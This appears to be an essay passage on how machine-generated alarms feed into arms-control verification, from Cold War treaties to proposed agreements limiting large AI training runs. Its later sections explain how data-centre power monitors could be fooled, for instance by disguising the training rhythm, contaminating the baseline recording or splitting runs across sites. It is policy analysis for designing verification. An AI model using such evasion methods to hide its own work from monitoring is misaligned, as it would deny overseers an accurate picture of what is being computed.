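The argument over Iran was partly about what role the IAEA's software had played. A machine's finding can have three roles in a treaty dispute. As a lead, inspectors use it only to decide where to look. As corroboration, a government weighs it with other evidence. As an agreed trigger, it automatically entitles the other side to an inspection under terms the parties set beforehand.

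### Lead, corroboration or trigger

The IAEA uses AI only for leads, where mistakes do little harm. If a false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to check, an inspectorate can tolerate hundreds of them for every real discovery. The accused state doesn't have to trust the model, because any later charge will rest on things people can see and measure. But a lead is of little use unless somebody has the right to follow it up and is willing to do so.

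Corroboration helps most when the other evidence is incomplete. Suppose an insider's report has persuaded a government that there is a 30 per cent chance of a secret plant at some site, and a model then raises an alarm there with a likelihood ratio of 10. The chance rises to 81 per cent, which might justify an inspection that the insider's report alone would not. This calculation holds only if the model's error rates apply to sites like that one and the two pieces of evidence are independent. If investigators found the insider by questioning people at a site the model had already flagged, the government may be counting the alarm twice.

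In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements and propose automatic triggers for inspections under a future treaty on AI. They argue that states tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally, so a treaty should not depend on anyone's willingness to accuse. A trigger also spares the inspected state some embarrassment, since the visit follows from a rule. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty offers a precedent, as it gave each side the right to send inspectors to any test the other planned at more than 35 kilotons.

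That trigger was a number the testing state declared itself. If a classifier triggered inspections instead, both sides would have to accept the model, the threshold and the expected number of false alarms in advance, and each false alarm would lead to an inspection. The monitored state would also know the threshold and could try to stay just below it.

### Does automated search make everyone a suspect?

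A sceptic may object that automated search makes every action suspect. Inspectors used to concentrate on a few declared plants, but software can score every new building, shipment and research paper in a country.

An inspectorate can screen every treaty member without accusing any of them, provided an alarm leads only to a quick second check. Everyone who boards an aeroplane walks through a metal detector, and nobody takes the beep as a charge of terrorism. Applying one test to all members can also be fairer than letting officials pick the countries they already distrust. The comparison with airports fails if alarms reach the press or a rival government before a person has looked at them, so the inspectorate should keep unreviewed alarms to itself. It could also choose some inspections at random, so that a visit wouldn't imply suspicion.

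The objection is stronger when it concerns what a search reveals beyond compliance. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that records meant only to show compliance with an AI agreement could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better tools. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a determined government.

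### Questions before accusations

The least confrontational response to an alarm is to ask the other party about it privately. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have ten days to answer such a question. Some treaties also set up a consultative commission, a standing body where the parties' experts can raise puzzling observations without publicity.

The Standing Consultative Commission, a commission of this kind, handled an early case in 1973, after American satellites detected unfamiliar silos under construction at Soviet missile bases. Silos for launching missiles would have violated the strategic arms agreement that the two countries had signed the year before. American delegates raised the matter in the commission, and their Soviet counterparts replied that the silos were for launch control. Later intelligence confirmed this. If the United States had publicly accused the Soviet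 Union of a violation in the first week, the accusation would have been wrong and hard to retract.

If the answer does not satisfy the other side, the next step may be managed access, an inspection in which the host shields its secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. Shielding can itself cause disputes. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, let each side cover its warheads while inspectors counted the bumps under the covers. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, note that Russian inspectors disliked the rigid covers on American Trident missiles because they suspected the covers might hide more than eight warheads.

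A challenge inspection is the most confrontational of these steps because requesting one implies an accusation. That may be one reason why no state has requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The routine presence of inspectors implies no accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watched every truck that left, and could look inside one without anyone alleging a violation.

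### After detection, what?

In 1961, when governments were arguing about how well instruments could detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after detection. A government tempted to cheat considers both the chance of discovery and the response it would face. If it expects only a diplomatic protest, even perfect detection may not deter it.

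Governments have good reason to answer Iklé's question by agreeing on responses before any alarm. After one, governments that would lose trade through sanctions have a motive to find the evidence weak, while the suspect's rivals have a motive to find it strong. During negotiations, governments don't yet know whether they will be the accuser or the accused, so each has some interest in fair rules.

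Daley proposes that the parties to an AI agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, starting with measures such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. Such measures suit uncertain evidence because a government can reverse them if the alarm proves false. No irreversible measure should follow automatically from a machine's output, even if the parties have firmly agreed on the threshold.

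The number of inspections also has to be a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept about tremors that might have been nuclear tests; as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

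### Inspections by satellite

Morić and Korda wrote their report for the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University three months before New START was due to expire. They wanted the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits and check them without on-site inspections, which Russia opposed. Each side would use what they call "cooperative technical means" to make its forces easier to monitor by satellite. It would open the doors of missile silos when a satellite passed over, paint identifying codes on bombers, and tell the other side before loading a missile.

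Machine learning would count and classify bombers in radar images and help monitor warhead stores. The host could lay metal chains across the stores' access roads, which a lorry would move but wind would not. An algorithm would compare successive radar images and alert remote inspectors if the chains were disturbed.

The alert would be a lead to follow up, because the chains are meant to let vehicles through in an emergency and a fire engine could set it off. The proposal includes a consultative body where the inspecting side could ask the host what had happened. It also lets the inspecting side choose which silos to look into and when, up to a yearly limit. The inspecting side could use an alert to choose a silo without mentioning the alert, and an innocent host could answer the suspicion by opening the silo door.

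Satellites could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, and a state might pass off the loading of a missile as maintenance. Loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass overhead more often than that to catch it. Morić and Korda would judge compliance by inconsistencies over a long period, such as an abnormal amount of maintenance, rather than by single incidents. This is a sensible way to detect a large build-up, but a state could still cheat with a few weapons.

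They also regard a refusal to cooperate or clarify as a better sign of noncompliance than anything inspectors usually find. Their own account of New START is a reason for caution. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but in January 2025 the US government judged with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. The refusal was serious in itself, but it was poor evidence of how many weapons Russia had.

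In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. The treaty expired in February 2026 without the interim agreement that Morić and Korda proposed.

### An AI system for the biological weapons treaty

On 23 September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention, and said the United States would lead the work. The promise was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had shown little interest in the subject afterwards. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

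An alarm cannot serve any of the three roles under the treaty as it stands. The treaty provides no inspectors who could follow a lead, no inspections whose evidence an alarm could corroborate, and no right of inspection that an alarm could trigger. A member can call a consultative meeting, as Russia did in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but the meeting has no power to order an inspection.

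The technical problem is also harder than for missiles. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and Fluegel notes that an observer cannot readily tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme. Even a classifier that recognised every fermenter in the world would not show which ones were being used to make weapons. Experts disagree about how useful AI could be for verifying the treaty, but according to Fluegel none of them thinks AI could verify it alone.

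The American follow-up was modest. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a long-time observer of the treaty's meetings, describes a speech by DiNanno, the official who later accused China of a secret nuclear test, at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA, and might "possibly support eventual verification measures". DiNanno did not mention AI in the last paragraph of the speech, which dealt with verification itself. The United States submitted no working paper. The working group on strengthening the treaty failed to finish its report that month and scheduled three more weeks of meetings for 2026.

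The US government does not appear to have published a design for the system since then. The uses DiNanno listed could still be worthwhile. Software could compare a state's annual declaration with its scientific publications and draft questions for its government. That would be less than the president promised, but it would improve on what the treaty has now by providing leads and a polite way to follow them up.

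### A data centre raises an alarm

No treaty limits the development of AI, but researchers have begun to work out how states might verify one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argued that nuclear arms control had already solved most of the foreseeable problems in checking large-scale AI training through its hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude more cautiously in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

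*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

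Suppose an agreement on AI is in force, and a data centre has declared that it only runs existing models for customers (inference). One night, a classifier connected to its power meter labels the activity "training".

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective disguise in the paper, it still caught 87 per cent of runs within a day, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. In a small-scale test, that disguise also made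 training take 93 per cent more computation.

Measurements on real hardware are also promising, though on a very small scale. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cables of one chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They have not tested the classifier on other chips.

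Quite ordinary work could have set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues list several possibilities:

- testing a finished model on a large batch of questions
- servers that do nothing but read users' prompts under a steady load
- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle
- the chips' own power controls, which can make consumption oscillate

The data centre might also be training a model that the agreement allows. The draft bans runs above a certain size, but the rhythm shows only that something like training is going on. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their program would also detect permitted runs and could not measure their size.

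These possibilities matter more than one would expect from the published error rates. Suppose that one data centre in 1,000 is breaking the agreement. With 87 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an alarm would mean a 47 per cent chance of a violation. If another 5 per cent of data centres are doing innocent work that always triggers the alarm, the chance falls to 1.7 per cent.

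### Checking against declared work

An alternative is to record what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on one chip. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspectorate would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together, as they should if thousands of them are training one model.

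This method also needs a complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97 per cent of idle time. An inspectorate could make the same mistake by recording only part of the declared work, and an honest operator would then appear to be cheating constantly.

The inspectorate would notice that failure, but it might not notice one caused by an operator secretly training a model while inspectors made the recording that sets the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of that recording made the monitor miss every instance of one kind of hidden training, without raising extra alarms on declared work. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, but that test would not have exposed this problem, because the monitor still detected ordinary training.

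### What could confirm the alarm?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Data traffic might be particularly useful here because chips training one model together must exchange data constantly, while separate copies of a model answering test questions have little reason to.

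Inspectors could also ask whether the data centre had enough unexplained computing time for a forbidden run. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. The number of chip-hours needed for 10^24 operations is then:

10^24 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000

A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If sealed logs (records that nobody can alter unnoticed) account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain, about half of what the run would need. If the logs account for only 90 per cent, the remaining 720,000 would be enough. A cheat could also spread the run over two months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of unaccounted-for chip-hours. They would also need a reliable chip inventory, because chips missing from it would not appear in the total.

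The logs might be false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests re-running part of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust. If 10 per cent of the entries were false and re-running always exposed a false one, checking 29 random entries would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. No such data centre exists, and the paper calls creating one "a tall order".

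Insiders could explain things the numbers don't show, such as who ordered the run and what it was for. The draft agreement would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum, but a state could still stop its employees from contacting anyone. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest regular in-person interviews in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which would also make it less obvious who had talked.

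Much of this evidence would disappear far faster than uranium particles do.

| Evidence | What it could show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Whether the rhythm fits training | Lost at once unless a meter records them |
| Chip memory | The model and data in use | Until the job ends or someone cuts the power |
| Logs | How the operator used its chip-hours | Until someone deletes them, unless a copy is sealed elsewhere |
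| Saved code, data and model versions | Whether re-running the work gives the logged result | Until someone deletes them |
| Chips | Whether there was enough computing power | Years, if nobody moves them |
| Insiders | The purpose and size of the run | Years, but the state can threaten them |

### From alarm to inspection

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. A forbidden run on 10,000 H100s would take just under three days, so the operator could finish it, copy the model and wipe the machines before the answer was due. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Daley argues that finding a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

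A worried government could skip the questions and request a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, and meanwhile officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the Council would have to approve by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. A suspect would find it much harder to block an inspection under the chemical weapons rule, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it.

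An automatic trigger would remove that veto, but false alarms would often set it off. Suppose a country has 200 monitored data centres and inspectors repeat the day-long power test at each one every day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, they can expect 73 false alarms a year. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Even if every data centre complied with the agreement, the inspectors would use up that allowance before the end of April. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who favour automatic triggers, say that the triggers still need to be calibrated.

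The parties could make the first automatic step much less burdensome than an inspection. An alarm might oblige the operator to preserve its logs and saved models for 30 days, and to deposit a sealed copy that nobody could open without a further decision. This would keep the operator from using the five days it has to answer to destroy evidence, and a false alarm would take up only some of its storage space. Inspectors could reduce the number of alarms by keeping a list of each data centre's known innocent rhythms, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest, though an operator that knew the list could make its training imitate one of them.

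Inspections also have to protect trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American drug industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s to protect its trade secrets, and recommends inspecting only the largest data centres. That would make an agreement easier to accept but also easier to evade, because operators may be able to spread one large training run over many smaller sites, as Scher and Thiergart warn.

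The published proposals cover detection in more detail than responses. Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect violations and leave enforcement to later research. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does answer Iklé's question. Given "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, a member could take "protective actions" that include cyber sabotage and military attacks on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. The attacking state must explain itself publicly, and the Council must review the action. But the articles on inspections and protective actions set no standard for credible evidence. A government that feared a training run would finish in three days could easily call the situation an emergency and treat a classifier's label as sufficient evidence.

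It is also unclear what a refusal to cooperate would prove. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a procedural violation. The second option is safer because a data centre may also do secret military work, which could give an innocent government a strong reason to keep inspectors out. If refusal is itself a breach of the agreement, the other side can accuse that government of denying access and impose the agreed penalty without claiming to know what the chips were doing.
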